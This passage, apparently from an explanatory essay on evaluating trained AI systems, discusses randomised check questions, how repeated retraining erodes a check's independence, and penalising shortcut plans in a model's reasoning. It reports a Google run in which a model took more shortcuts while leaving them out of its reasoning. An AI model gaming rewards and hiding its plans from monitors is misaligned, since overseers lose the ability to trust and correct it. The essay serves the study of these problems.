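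Yang and colleagues found that drawing new questions from the same list makes it harder for a system to rely on any one of them. However, a fault that the whole list misses will go undetected whichever questions are drawn. New questions are more useful if someone writes them after studying the trained system's output, including a sample that passed the check. Someone has to repeat this work as the system changes, which uses up some of the time the simple check was meant to save.

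The remaining option is to use some checks only for measurement, as Yang and colleagues did with their stronger judge. But a check can lose its independence without being part of the reward. If a company keeps retraining a model until a version passes, a bad model gets repeated chances, like a system that can resubmit a rejected schedule. The company is then selecting for versions that pass, as training would, but more slowly. It could limit the damage by deciding in advance how often to use the check and by replacing it after a failure.

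Keeping a check out of training also removes a direct way to fix the problems it finds. If a company sees a model planning a shortcut in its reasoning and penalises the plan, it risks repeating the result of Google's run, in which the model took a larger share of its shortcuts without mentioning them. The company can still change the task so that the shortcut no longer earns a reward, which doesn't teach the model to leave the plan out of its reasoning.
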